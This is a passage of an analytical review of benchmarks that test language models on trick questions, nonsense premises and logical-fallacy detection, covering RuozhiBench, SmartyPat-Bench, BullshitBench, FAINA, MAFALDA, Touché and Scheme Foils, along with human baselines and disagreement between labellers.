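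Zhai and colleagues give a figure of over 90% for people but describe no human test. FLUB's three testers scored about that much, but they were picking from four options in Chinese, and nobody rated their explanations from 0 to 4. Subtracting 62 from 90 therefore doesn't measure the gap between models and people.

For 342 of the questions in RuozhiBench, annotators made small edits to produce an ordinary counterpart. One original question is whether going for a run is a good way to cool down, since running faster makes more wind. Its counterpart is about turning on the air conditioner instead. Zhai and colleagues compared three models this way, and all three got clearly higher ratings on the ordinary questions. This comparison is better evidence than the headline figure because the topic and most of the wording stay the same, and a judge that rates too generously would presumably do so for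 both versions.

The judges also got different instructions for the two versions. They rated answers to ordinary questions for accuracy and completeness, but answers to trick questions only on whether they exposed the trap. That may explain some of the difference, so I'd trust the direction of the difference much more than its size.

The two-choice version doesn't need ratings at test time. Llama 3.1 70B picked the better answer 78% of the time, GPT-4o 77% and Claude 3 Haiku 70%, where guessing gives 50%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, chose the first answer every time. GPT-4o was right 81% of the time when the better answer came first and 72% when it came second, which suggests it was unsure on a fair number of questions. The same three judges had decided which answer was better, usually by a margin of more than two points. That removes the borderline cases, but a trap that all three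 judges missed would still cause errors in the answer key.

### English jokes and false alarms

The closest English equivalent to Ruozhiba is r/ShittyAskScience, a Reddit forum for bad science questions. A typical post asks, "Why do meteors always land in craters?" To build SmartyPat-Bench, Xu and colleagues collected 251,052 posts from the forum, took the 2,500 with the most upvotes, and kept 502 after checking them by hand. They published the work in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026, but the models in it date from early 2025 or before.

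Two of the researchers labelled each post with one or more of 14 fallacy types. The meteor question reverses cause and effect. "If smoking is so bad for you, how come it cures salmon?" is an equivocation, because "cure" changes its meaning. The researchers also rewrote the questions as statements, so the meteor post became "Since we always find meteors in craters, therefore craters cause meteors." This makes a label easier to check, but it also states the bad inference, which the joke leaves readers to work out.

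Forum users have their favourites. False premises, equivocations and false analogies make up almost 80% of the labels, and the three rarest types together make up less than 2%. To get more examples of the rare ones, Xu and colleagues wrote rules in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules for combining them. For the fallacy of composition, which assumes that a whole shares the properties of its parts, the method works like this:

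1. The researchers write down some example facts. A chimney survives a fire, the chimney is part of a building, and the building does not survive a fire.
2. They add a rule. If a part has a property, and the whole it belongs to lacks that property, the combination makes a fallacy of composition.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the rule and the examples and writes 20 new sets of facts.
4. Prolog keeps only the sets that satisfy the rule.
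5. Claude turns each remaining set into a sentence in the style of the forum, for instance that the building must have survived the fire because its chimney did.

The rule for false analogy produces the argument that kids grow into adults, so a kidney should grow into an "adult-ney". A language model wrote the facts, so they may be false even though Prolog guarantees that they have the right form.

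Xu and colleagues used rules for 11 of the 14 fallacy types. For the other three, which include equivocation, Claude did well enough when they just asked it for examples. The rules helped most with faults in the structure of the argument. GPT-4o scored each sentence from 0 to 3 on how well it showed the intended fallacy. Sentences about parts and wholes averaged 3.0 with the rules and 2.0 without them.

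#### Detection

For the detection test, Xu and colleagues mixed the 502 posts with 502 sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages. The nine models they tested missed very few fallacies but wrongly flagged many sound sentences as fallacies. The project's website, SocratesEval's *Socrates or Smarty Pants*, lists results for 17 model versions from May 2025. F1 scores range from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode to 0.93 for DeepSeek V3.

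The website also reports a "false positive" figure of 41% for Gemini. This is consistent with Gemini's F1 score only if it means the share of Gemini's flags that were wrong, rather than the share of sound texts that it flagged. With equal numbers of sound and fallacious texts, that implies Gemini flagged about 70% of the sound ones. The same calculation gives about 10% for DeepSeek V3. Gemini's F1 score of 0.73 is only slightly above the 0.67 it would get by flagging every text.

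Xu and colleagues attribute models' objections to sound sentences to overanalysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, rejected the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board as too general. But the prompt may be just as responsible, because it introduces the material as "sentences with logical errors", which implies that every sentence contains one.

The low number of misses probably also makes the models look better than they are. The fallacies came from a joke forum and the sound sentences from ordinary web pages, so a model could separate many of them by tone alone. A test that included sound questions in the same joking style would have been much harder.

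#### Classification

Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right type appeared anywhere in the model's list. Under this rule, the models averaged between 37% and 52% on the Reddit posts and between 57% and 87% on the generated sentences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did best on the posts, but it also gave 1,836 labels to 502 posts, far more than any other model. o3-mini, which gave the shortest lists, did best under a second rule that subtracted points for wrong labels. Models that reason before answering tended to do worse at detection and better at classification. The averages are also unreliable because they count every type equally, and two types seem to have only three posts each.

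Nobody gave people the same detection or classification test, so SmartyPat-Bench can't show whether people are ahead.

### Trick questions and nonsense in 2026

The clearest recent comparison with people comes from SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations, and verbal tricks. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, its makers designed the 213 six-option questions to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. People averaged 83.7%, while an early version of the SimpleBench page listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%, about half that.

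The introduction on the SimpleBench site still ranks people above every model, with Claude Fable closest at 81.9%. But by 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% on the leaderboard, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

That puts the best models level with people on this test, though not clearly ahead. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all nine were equally good, chance would give their average a margin of error of about five points either way. The standard prompt also includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a trick question. The total covers three kinds of question, so it doesn't show how the models did on the verbal tricks alone.

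Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is closer to the open questions of RuozhiBench, but its nonsense sounds professional. According to Arena, a site that ranks AI models, it has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real terminology but make no sense. One concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, which lawyers don't measure. Three judge models classify each answer as clearly rejecting the question, expressing some doubt, or treating the question as sensible.

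The results vary far more than on SimpleBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 rejected 78%, but GPT-5.4 rejected only 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. The GPT and Claude models have improved, since GPT-4o rejected 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 43%. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change to late 2025, when Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time.

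A model's size and general strength don't explain these differences, and low-scoring models may still notice the nonsense. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent analysis of 8,000 answers, notes that a model gets zero if it spots the problem but helps anyway. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it, and all three judges failed the answer.

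About 6% of the failed answers contain an explicit warning of this sort. Upgrading them all to "some doubt" would raise no company's average by more than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the ranking would hold. But the benchmark measures whether a model tells the user that the question is nonsense, and to do that the model must both spot the fault and be willing to contradict people. It makes little difference to the user which of the two is missing. As Ashita Orbis concedes, a model's doubts do not protect someone who gets a detailed protocol from it for a made-up medical concept.

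A more serious problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model could score 100% by objecting to everything. This is a realistic concern because Gemini 3 Flash rejected most of the true presuppositions in Wang and colleagues' cancer questions. Without sound questions of equal difficulty, we can't tell how much of Claude's 91% comes from recognizing nonsense rather than from a tendency to object.

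BullshitBench has no human baseline either, and most people would probably do badly on it because its questions can require specialist knowledge. For example, it takes some legal knowledge to be sure that "fiduciary intensity" is not a real term, whereas anyone can work out that a swimmer needs a head.

The best models now match people on multiple-choice trick questions. For open questions with a nonsensical premise, there is no human score to compare with, and the models of early 2026 ranged from excellent to very poor. Arena's figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. The FLUB, RuozhiBench and SmartyPat-Bench scores are older still, and are for models that few people would now choose to use.

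### Why the early tests favoured people

Some of the original gap came from how researchers chose the texts. Suppose a person and a model each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions the model got wrong, the model will score 0 on the new test and the person will score about 90. Keeping the 100 the person got wrong would reverse the result.

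None of the tests went that far, but several favored people in a similar way. Readers of a joke forum upvote a post when they see the joke, so a text that fooled most of them would be unlikely to reach SmartyPat-Bench's top 2,500. FLUB's wrong options imitate models' mistakes, so models probably choose them more often than people do. SimpleBench was designed around questions that are easy for people and hard for models. This kind of advantage fades as newer models make different mistakes. Part of the rise in SimpleBench scores from 42% to 87% may therefore reflect a change in which questions models get wrong, though the rise is too large to dismiss.

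FLUB also depends on knowledge of Chinese language and culture, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. One text complains about queueing for over an hour in the United States "because of Captain America", which is funny only in Chinese, where the superhero's name can also mean that American queues are long. This dependence can't be the main reason for the low scores, though, because GPT-4-Turbo, an American model, beat every Chinese model tested at choosing explanations.

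RuozhiBench avoids much of the problem by leaving out posts that don't translate, but this slightly changes what it tests. Puns are especially likely to be dropped, and most of the remaining questions depend on everyday common sense. English jokes also rely on cultural knowledge. In one SmartyPat-Bench post, a user asks why Snape killed Dumbledore if people hate spoilers, and a reader who doesn't know Harry Potter won't get the joke. A human baseline on such texts therefore applies to people who share the background of the forum's users.

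The last difficulty is leakage, since a model may have seen the test during training. Ruozhiba's posts have been on the open web for years, and some developers have deliberately trained on them. Zhai and colleagues name two projects that did so to improve logical reasoning in Chinese, one at the company behind the Baichuan models. Li and colleagues have also put FLUB's data online, including the correct explanations, and a post with its explanation would help a model more than the post alone.

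Leakage raises models' scores, so it can't explain why the early models did badly. But it makes a high score on an old collection hard to interpret. New texts would avoid this problem, and SmartyPat's generator can produce many of them. The models in that study classified the new sentences much better than the old Reddit posts, whereas memorisation of the posts would have had the opposite effect. However, the new sentences may be easier, because the generator builds each one to show a single fallacy as clearly as possible.

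## Collections of real arguments and propaganda labelled by people

Newspaper columns and social media posts, unlike trick questions, rarely come with an answer key, so readers have to decide whether a text contains a fallacy, where it begins and what to call it. Researchers collect these decisions to train models and score the models' answers.

### How researchers build a collection

Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, describe the process in unusual detail. Their collection, FAINA, consists of Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health. They built it in four steps:

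1. **Choosing texts.** They searched for 436 keywords and kept the ten most liked and shared posts on each topic for every month from 2019 to 2022, which gave 1,440 posts.
2. **Listing the types.** They took 41 fallacy types from earlier work, tried them on 15% of the posts and merged those with similar definitions, leaving 20.
3. **Labelling.** Two experts separately marked every passage that contained a fallacy and gave it a type.
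4. **Settling disputes.** The experts compared their labels in five rounds, starting with 60 posts and ending with 720. They corrected slips of attention but kept both labels where both readings held up.

Labelling the FAINA posts took about 380 person-hours, or 16 minutes of labour per post, and produced 11,064 marked passages. Two of the 20 fallacy types, loaded language and appeal to emotion, account for 41% of these passages. A score on FAINA therefore depends heavily on spotting emotional wording, which need not involve a fallacy.

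Most other collections differ in their last step, which reduces the labels to a single answer through a vote, a discussion or a senior expert's decision.

#### One post with two sets of labels

A June 2021 post in FAINA begins, in translation, "American study: mutation spreads four times faster". It ends by saying that something is needed, but uses a symbol instead of a noun for the thing needed. Ramponi and Tonelli show the labels that both experts gave the post.

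Both experts marked "American study" as an appeal to authority and as vague, presumably because the post doesn't identify the study. The first expert marked all the rest as evading the burden of proof, and the last few words also as a hasty generalization. The second expert didn't mark the claim about the mutation, but marked the final clause as "doubt", which means questioning the credibility of someone or something.

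The first expert has a case because the post gives no name, link or figure that readers could check. But the second could reply that the post does offer a study as support, and that "appeal to authority" already covers the weakness of that support. Neither has misread the post. To settle the disagreement, they would need a new rule on whether one fault can have two labels.

FadeIT, the 2026 contest that uses FAINA, scores each system against both experts and averages the results. On this post, a program that reproduced the first expert's four labels would get an F1 of 1.00 against that expert and 0.57 against the other, for an average of 0.79. A program would get the highest possible average, 0.82, by listing all five labels that either expert used, although neither expert chose all five.

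#### Where the experts disagreed

Researchers often measure agreement on marked passages with gamma, which corrects for chance like kappa but also accounts for partly overlapping passages. FAINA's experts reached 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 when the types also had to match, so most of their disagreement was about which passages to mark.

The annotators agreed most on doubt and slogans (0.71 each), and least on vagueness (0.37) and cherry picking (0.34). A reader can recognise a slogan from the text alone, but has to know what evidence the writer left out to recognise cherry picking.

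### Texts that someone wrote to contain a fallacy

The LOGIC collection (2022) has 2,449 short examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from educational and quiz websites. One earlier prompting method identified the right type 49% of the time. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, reached 74.2% with o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it similar labelled examples with explanations, along with descriptions of how each fallacy is typically worded. The model scored 61.7% when given only the list of fallacy names.

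Part of that gain probably came from learning LOGIC's conventions. Its "hasty generalization" class also contains slippery slopes, and its "intentional fallacy" class contains moved goalposts and shifted burdens of proof. A model can't infer these groupings from the class names. When Papadopulos and colleagues kept only the types that LOGIC shares with a collection of Reddit comments, o4-mini scored about 90%, though having fewer types to choose from also makes the task easier.

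When o4-mini was also asked for the five descriptions that best fitted each example, its first choice had the right type 66.7% of the time, and the right type was among the five 88.5% of the time. This suggests that many errors were near misses, although adding four random guesses from the other 12 types would already have raised the score to about 78%.

The comments in CoCoLoFa (2024) look more natural, but crowd workers wrote them for the collection, with help from a language model. The workers read news articles and wrote 7,706 comments, each containing one of eight types of fallacy or none. The CoCoLoFa paper reports a detection F1 of 0.86 for a trained classifier, and Navyansh Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, reports 0.87, so the best trained classifiers have hardly improved.

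That score doesn't carry over well to other texts. When Singh tested a classifier trained only on CoCoLoFa with 300 other arguments, mostly from Reddit, it wrongly flagged 64% of the sound ones. This is partly because the test set was designed to include misleading cases. About 60% of its sound arguments contain phrases such as "experts say" that often accompany fallacies. A random sample of comments would probably have caused fewer false alarms.

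The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Two Llama models scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on the Reddit set with carefully developed prompts, but between 0.63 and 0.72 when Singh simply asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy. Half of the arguments are sound, so a program that always answered yes would score 0.67.

### Touché's original and rewritten comments

The 2026 Touché contest shows most clearly how much explicit wording helps in detecting fallacies. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* reports that the contest uses Reddit comments with eight fallacy types and that its sound arguments resemble fallacies, which is rare in these collections. According to Touché's guidelines for entrants (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced two versions of every comment. The base version adds context from the discussion so that the comment makes sense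 on its own. The enhanced version also makes the faulty reasoning more explicit.

For example, in the enhanced version of the comment about Hondas, the writer now says that two cars are all the proof anyone needs. Claude knew the correct labels when it wrote these versions, so the wording can reveal them.

Touché (2026) published these results:

| System | Detection, base | Detection, enhanced | Naming the type, base | Naming the type, enhanced |
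|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ranked entry | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Word-frequency classifier | – | 0.88 | – | 0.95 |
| Organisers' language model | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The scores are macro F1. The word-frequency classifier uses only the words a text contains, so its scores of 0.88 and 0.95 suggest that much of the enhanced test can be solved from vocabulary alone. The base scores better indicate how a system would do on ordinary comments, although even the base texts are tidier than the originals.

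The best base entry caught 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments. The recall figures imply a test of only 233 arguments, so the entry's score has a margin of error of about five points either way. Entries built on Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, scored 0.74, the same as a trained version of RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019. The organisers' own language model flagged 77% of both the fallacies and the sound arguments, so it was no better than chance. A weak result from one prompted model is little evidence of what the best systems can do.

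### News, debates and dialogue

Scores are lower on real texts in which people have marked passages. In 2020, SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, ran a task on 536 news articles labelled with 14 propaganda techniques. The best entries scored about 0.52 at finding the passages and 0.62 at naming the technique in a passage already marked. These results predate modern chatbots. Later SemEval tasks covered 23 techniques in several languages, and then memes.

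People also found the labels difficult to apply. Helwe and colleagues report that agreement between labellers of the 2019 news collection on which this work is based, measured by gamma, was initially 0.26 and rose to 0.60 after they reconciled their differences.

FadeIT is a more recent test of a similar kind. The best entry scored 0.56 at listing the fallacy types in a post. The top three runs all used models pretrained on Italian text and then trained on the labelled posts. Other teams prompted or trained larger language models, including some from OpenAI, but ranked lower. In Ramponi and colleagues' tests, two small open models from 2024 scored 0.21 and 0.23 without training on the labelled posts.

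Confusion between similar types explains little of this difficulty. On the harder task of marking exact passages, Ramponi and colleagues' best trained model scored 0.33, and giving it half credit for closely related types raised the score to only 0.37. The model's main weakness was low recall, meaning that it left many of the passages experts had marked unmarked or gave them the wrong type.

Papadopulos and colleagues also tested o4-mini on fallacies from US presidential debates. It chose the correct type from a list in 67% of cases. A program that always answered "emotional language" would have scored 62.5%, because that was the correct label for most of the test cases. When the prompt included a similar labelled example of each type, o4-mini reached 82%.

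MentalManip (2024) contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Labellers decided whether one speaker was manipulating another, which technique the speaker used and which weakness in the victim it exploited. This required them to judge a relationship over several turns rather than check whether premises support a conclusion. Models from 2024 did poorly on the dataset, but that result is too old to describe current models.

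### MAFALDA and several acceptable answers

Helwe and colleagues built MAFALDA by merging four earlier collections into 9,745 texts. They then spent 130 person-hours relabelling 200 of the texts from scratch, using a list of more than 20 types of fallacy. For 28.5% of the relabelled texts, the new labels had nothing in common with the old ones. Some of this difference comes from the new list of types, but some earlier labels were also incomplete. The crowd workers who labelled the Reddit texts had checked each comment for only one type of fallacy, so a comment labelled "no fallacy" could contain a different one.

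Helwe and colleagues gave each passage a set of acceptable labels rather than a single correct one. In one passage, the argument is that a candidate won the last New Hampshire primary and will therefore win the next. This could be a false cause, if the first win has nothing to do with the second, or an oversimplified cause, since winning once makes a candidate better known but doesn't guarantee another win. A model gets full credit for either label.

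The set of acceptable labels for a passage can also include "no fallacy". For example, "Are you for America? Vote for me" might imply that everyone else is against America, which would be a false dilemma, but not every reader will see that implication. A model gets credit for flagging the passage and isn't penalized if it doesn't. About three in ten marked passages have more than one acceptable label.

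The scheme still depends on the researchers to think of every reasonable answer. Even with it, the volunteers in their human study found it hard to name the exact types.

| Collection | Texts | Types | Where the labels come from | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 2,449 examples | 13 | Teaching examples of named types | 74% accuracy at naming (2026) |
| CoCoLoFa | 7,706 comments | 8 | Writers asked to produce a given type | 0.87 at detection (2026) |
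| Touché 2026, base version | 233 in the detection test | 8 | Reddit labels, with a kappa of 0.52 in the source collection | 0.81 at detection, 0.86 at naming (2026) |
| FAINA | 1,440 posts | 20 | Two experts, with a gamma of 0.54 | 0.56 at listing types (2026) |
| SemEval 2020 | 536 articles | 14 | Trained labellers, with a gamma of 0.26 before and 0.60 after discussion in the 2019 collection | 0.62 at naming (2020) |
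| MAFALDA | 200 texts | more than 20 | Group discussion, with several labels allowed | 0.14 at naming (2023) |

The scores in the table are not comparable across rows because the tasks and scoring rules differ. All except the first are F1 scores.

### How well people do

At the coarsest level of MAFALDA's human study, which covers only whether a sentence contains any fallacy, the volunteers averaged 0.749 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.627. At sorting fallacies into three broad families (emotion, credibility and logic), the volunteers scored 0.352 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.201. The volunteers were much better at detecting fallacies than at classifying them, though the sample was tiny.

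Trained labellers also disagree about arguments written to be clear, so it is no surprise that people disagree about newspaper prose. Singh had GPT-4 write pairs of arguments, one sound and one fallacious, and checked them all by hand. In one easy pair, a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours. The sound conclusion is that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one is that he must be a terrible guitar player. Two raters labelled 100 of the arguments and disagreed on 16.

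There is less evidence about untrained readers. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people get worse at detecting fallacies when an AI gives the arguments an emotional framing. A human baseline measured on calmly worded examples may therefore overstate how well untrained readers detect fallacies in the texts they actually read.

In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the view that many people find fallacies hard to identify. They built a chatbot tutor that debates a learner who believes a fallacious argument. In one example, the learner thinks a candidate is unsuitable because his friend was involved in scandals. The tutor splits this argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. It then asks the learner to prove the assumption that a friend's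 scandals reflect on the candidate.

Twenty participants used the tutor and rated it above ordinary chatbots. These ratings measure how good the teaching seemed to the participants. Researchers would have to test laypeople on new arguments before and after the lessons to find out how well they spot fallacies and whether the tutor helps.

#### Jokes and newspaper paragraphs

The three people who took the FLUB test chose the right explanation of a Chinese joke from four options 93% of the time, while MAFALDA's volunteers scored 0.186 at naming fallacies. These results don't mean that people are good at understanding jokes but bad at analysing arguments.

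A Ruozhiba joke normally has one deliberate trap, and readers who see it will mostly explain it the same way. A newspaper paragraph may contain several fallacies or none, and its author may not have intended any of them. The reader has to decide how weak an argument must be to count as a fallacy, where the faulty passage begins and which of 20 overlapping names fits best. Even a reader who understands the paragraph perfectly can lose points on all three decisions.

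Human scores on jokes mostly measure whether people notice the fallacy, while human scores on newspaper paragraphs largely measure whether people make the same choices as a particular group of labellers. A model that outscores people on newspaper paragraphs may simply have learned those labellers' choices better.

### What disagreement does to a score

Whether low agreement between labellers limits how accurate a model can be depends on why they disagree. It is often described as a limit, on the grounds that no model can be more right than the people who wrote the answer key. The Reddit collection that Touché drew on had a kappa of 0.515. On a test with equal numbers of fallacious and sound arguments, two labellers with that kappa would agree about 76% of the time.

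If every argument has a right answer and labellers make independent mistakes, two labellers who agree 76% of the time must each be right about 86% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). Careful discussion could then remove most of the errors from the answer key, and a model could score well above 86%.

Suppose instead that labellers never make mistakes, but that some arguments are so ambiguous that each labeller in effect tosses a coin. Then nearly half of the arguments must be ambiguous, and no model could match the key more than about 76% of the time on average.

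Touché's best base entry matched the answer key 81% of the time. This slightly favours the first explanation, but the gap is only slightly larger than the margin of error, and Touché used only a selection of the original comments.

Both kinds of disagreement appear in a LOGIC example that Papadopulos and colleagues gave to four models. A teaching assistant suggests a few extra points for students who completed a hard assignment. The professor replies that if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason, students will stop working hard. The answer key labels the reply "extension fallacy", LOGIC's name for attacking an exaggerated version of someone's proposal, and o4-mini gave the same label. GPT-4.1 mini interpreted the reply as a claim that a small step leads to disaster and labelled it "hasty generalization", the class where LOGIC puts slippery slopes. That label is also reasonable, because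 the professor both exaggerates the proposal and predicts a bad outcome without evidence.

Gemma 3's answer attributed this argument to the professor: "if P then Q; Q is true; therefore P is true". The professor does not argue this, so the answer is simply a mistake. A scoring system that treats all disagreement as legitimate would accept Gemma's answer, while one that allows only a single answer would mark GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma equally wrong.

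Discussion can remove much of the disagreement between labellers, which is the best evidence that the disagreement is noise. On the news articles, agreement rose from 0.26 to 0.60 after discussion. But labellers may also agree after a discussion because one of them gave way. FAINA's experts became more reluctant to change their labels in the last round, when months of practice would have made them more careful. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that the experts understood the finer distinctions better by then. Agreement after discussion also stayed at about the same level throughout, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

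Readers sometimes disagree about whether a text is fallacious because they disagree about a fact, rather than because the text is ambiguous. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!", which is a sensible warning to a reader who thinks the virus spreads mainly via surfaces and an appeal to fear to one who doesn't. They count this as a legitimate difference of opinion, but a collection could settle it by stating what is known about how the virus spreads.

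FAINA corrects slips and keeps the remaining disagreement, which seems the most sensible compromise, at least for naming types. But it relies on only two experts. One marked 147 false analogies and the other 92, and two labellers are too few to show whether the extra passages are ambiguous or one expert is unusually strict. Ten labellers would show whether a passage divides people evenly or only one person disagrees.

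The score one labeller gets when marked against another under the same rules is a fairer target for a model than a perfect score. MAFALDA's volunteers scored 0.62 to 0.70 against each other at deciding whether a sentence contained a fallacy, and 0.09 to 0.14 at naming the exact type. Once a model reaches that level, a higher score may only mean that it has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answer key.

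## Controlled comparisons that show which cues models use

A detector's score on a labelled collection shows how often it matches the labels, but not why. A classifier that flags the talk-show host's climate argument may have detected that the host is not an expert, or it may flag every comment that contains the word "says". To find out which cues a classifier uses, researchers change one feature of a text, keep the rest the same and check whether the output changes.

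It is hard to improve a reason while keeping the rest of the text the same. A better reason usually has different wording, and often a different length and tone. Any of these differences might change the verdict.

### Sound arguments that share a fallacy's scheme

Most fallacy collections can't show whether a detector distinguishes good arguments from bad ones of the same kind, because they contain so few of the good ones. Singh and colleagues had two annotators review 183 texts that four collections label "none" or "valid". Only three were sound arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy in the study, and 85 were not arguments. A detector can label nearly all of these texts as non-fallacious without evaluating any reasoning, so a low false-positive rate on them is weak evidence that it recognizes sound arguments.

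A trained classifier's errors also suggested that detecting fallacies is harder for it than telling them apart. When ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa's news comments, misclassified a fallacious comment, it answered "none" 76.9% of the time and named the wrong fallacy otherwise. "None" is the most common label, which makes this error more likely, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found more such errors than expected by chance. These errors don't measure how often the classifier labels a comment fallacious when it isn't.

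To measure false alarms, Singh and colleagues wrote the missing arguments and published them in September 2026 as Scheme Foils. The procedure was as follows (the glacier examples are invented):

1. Take a fallacious comment: "A talk-show host says the glaciers here will be gone by 2050, so they will."
2. Have Gemini 2.5 Flash write a new argument for the same conclusion, with the same scheme, that passes the critical question: "A glaciologist who surveys this range says the glaciers here will be gone by 2050, so they will."
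3. Have Gemini write another sound argument on the same topic with a different scheme: "Surveyors measured 200 glaciers across these mountains and 190 had shrunk, so glaciers here are mostly shrinking."
4. Have a second model, DeepSeek, check the results, and drop any argument that uses the wrong scheme.

This left 655 same-scheme and 738 different-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa, plus smaller sets based on other collections. Gemini wrote every argument from scratch because an edited fallacy would keep some of its original words, and a classifier might react to those.

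ModernBERT flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own "none" comments but 58.9% of the same-scheme arguments. For a version trained on Reddit comments, the rates were 5.7% and 62.0%.

Three volunteers judged a sample of 72 of the same arguments, and a majority called 67 of them valid. ModernBERT flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments that the volunteers had accepted. The comparison favours the volunteers, because they saw the scheme and the critical question next to each argument and so knew what to check. According to Walton's theory, that should help a lot, but nobody has tested people without the question or models with it.

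#### The different-scheme control

The jump from 16.6% to 58.9% might occur because ModernBERT reacts to Gemini's style, or because careful arguments are harder to judge than forum posts. The different-scheme arguments are meant to rule out these explanations, since Gemini wrote them too, with the same care and on the same topics.

Singh and colleagues therefore counted how often the classifier labelled an argument with the original fallacy, which in the example is "appeal to authority". It did so for about 41% of the same-scheme arguments and 0.4% of the different-scheme ones. Neither style nor difficulty explains why so many of the errors use that one label. The classifier also labelled 85.9% of the different-scheme arguments with the fallacy that matches the scheme they use. For example, it would wrongly label the survey of 200 glaciers a hasty generalization.

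This is strong evidence that the classifier recognises schemes. But Singh and colleagues' results count against their further conclusion that it has learned which scheme an argument uses, "not whether it uses it correctly". The classifier's accuracy on CoCoLoFa implies that it names about 80% of real fallacies correctly. If soundness made no difference, it should have given the same fallacy names to about 80% of the sound arguments that use the same schemes, but it did so for only 41%. It may have been responding to soundness or to something that tends to go with it, such as a more measured tone.

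The 85.9% is probably inflated as well. Gemini's instructions for the different-scheme arguments included a check that a reader would identify the intended type, which they labelled with the fallacy's name. The instructions for the same-scheme arguments had no such check. A model asked for a sound argument that readers would recognise as a "slippery slope" may well produce a real slippery slope fallacy. A separate panel accepted only 77.5% of the 40 different-scheme arguments it judged.

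#### What counts as a sound appeal to an expert

For appeal to authority, one of the eight types, the classifier's flags may be correct by the standard it learned. *Label Over Logic?* takes its definitions from CoCoLoFa and a website about fallacies. Under its definition, offering an expert's word as the only evidence for a claim is an appeal to authority, even if the expert is genuine. The example given is an argument that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, says it is. By this definition, the glaciologist's argument and the talk-show host's are both fallacies.

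Scheme Foils treats a bare appeal to a real expert as sound. Gemini was told to swap in a real expert with only the minimum credential, which produces the kind of appeal that counts as a fallacy under the other definition. On a third collection, Argotario, ModernBERT flagged 78.8% of the sound appeals to authority but only 3 of 44 sound generalizations. The disagreement over expert appeals probably makes the average gap look larger than it should, but it can't explain the whole result, because the classifier also overused other fallacy labels.

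#### Claude and Qwen

Singh and colleagues repeated the test in August 2026 with three general models that had no special training for it. Each model got the list of eight fallacies and had to answer with one or "none". The models had thinking switched off and wrote no chain of thought. They may do better when they can reason first.

| Detector | CoCoLoFa's "none" comments flagged | Sound same-scheme arguments flagged | Difference with a yes-or-no question |
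|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (trained) | 16.6% | 58.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 points |

The increase is much smaller than ModernBERT's, and Qwen's is almost zero. All three models still labeled same-scheme arguments with the original fallacy's name more often than different-scheme ones, by 31 points for Sonnet 5, 46 for Haiku 4.5 and 26 for Qwen.

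The last column matters most to ordinary users. When asked only whether the argument committed a logical fallacy, all three models flagged the sound same-scheme arguments *less* often than CoCoLoFa's "none" comments. Singh and colleagues explain that a model given a list has to choose a type, and most "none" comments don't fit any of the eight. A simpler reason may be that a yes-or-no question covers every fallacy, including personal attacks and others missing from the list, and some "none" comments may well contain one.

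The conclusion that detectors misjudge sound arguments that resemble a fallacy depends on how the researcher asks. It holds for trained classifiers and, more weakly, for the Claude models when they have to pick from a list. It doesn't hold when someone pastes an argument into a chatbot and asks whether it is fallacious.

#### Arguments that nobody wrote for the test

As a check on the machine-written arguments, the annotators also looked for sound same-scheme arguments already in the collections. They confirmed 10 of 25 hand-picked candidates, which made 13 with the three from the random sample. ModernBERT flagged 7 of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used other schemes and 5 of 85 texts that were not arguments. It labelled one comment that cited the scientific consensus on climate change as an appeal to the majority.

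The direction matches the main result, but 7 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from 29% to 77%. The Touché contest has a larger sample of sound comments that resemble fallacies. ModernBERT flagged 26.2% of those, compared with 16.3% of ordinary "none" comments from Reddit and 42.9% of the Scheme Foils arguments based on Reddit. It flagged 24.6% of the same Touché comments in their raw form, so a machine rewrite by itself adds little to the rate.

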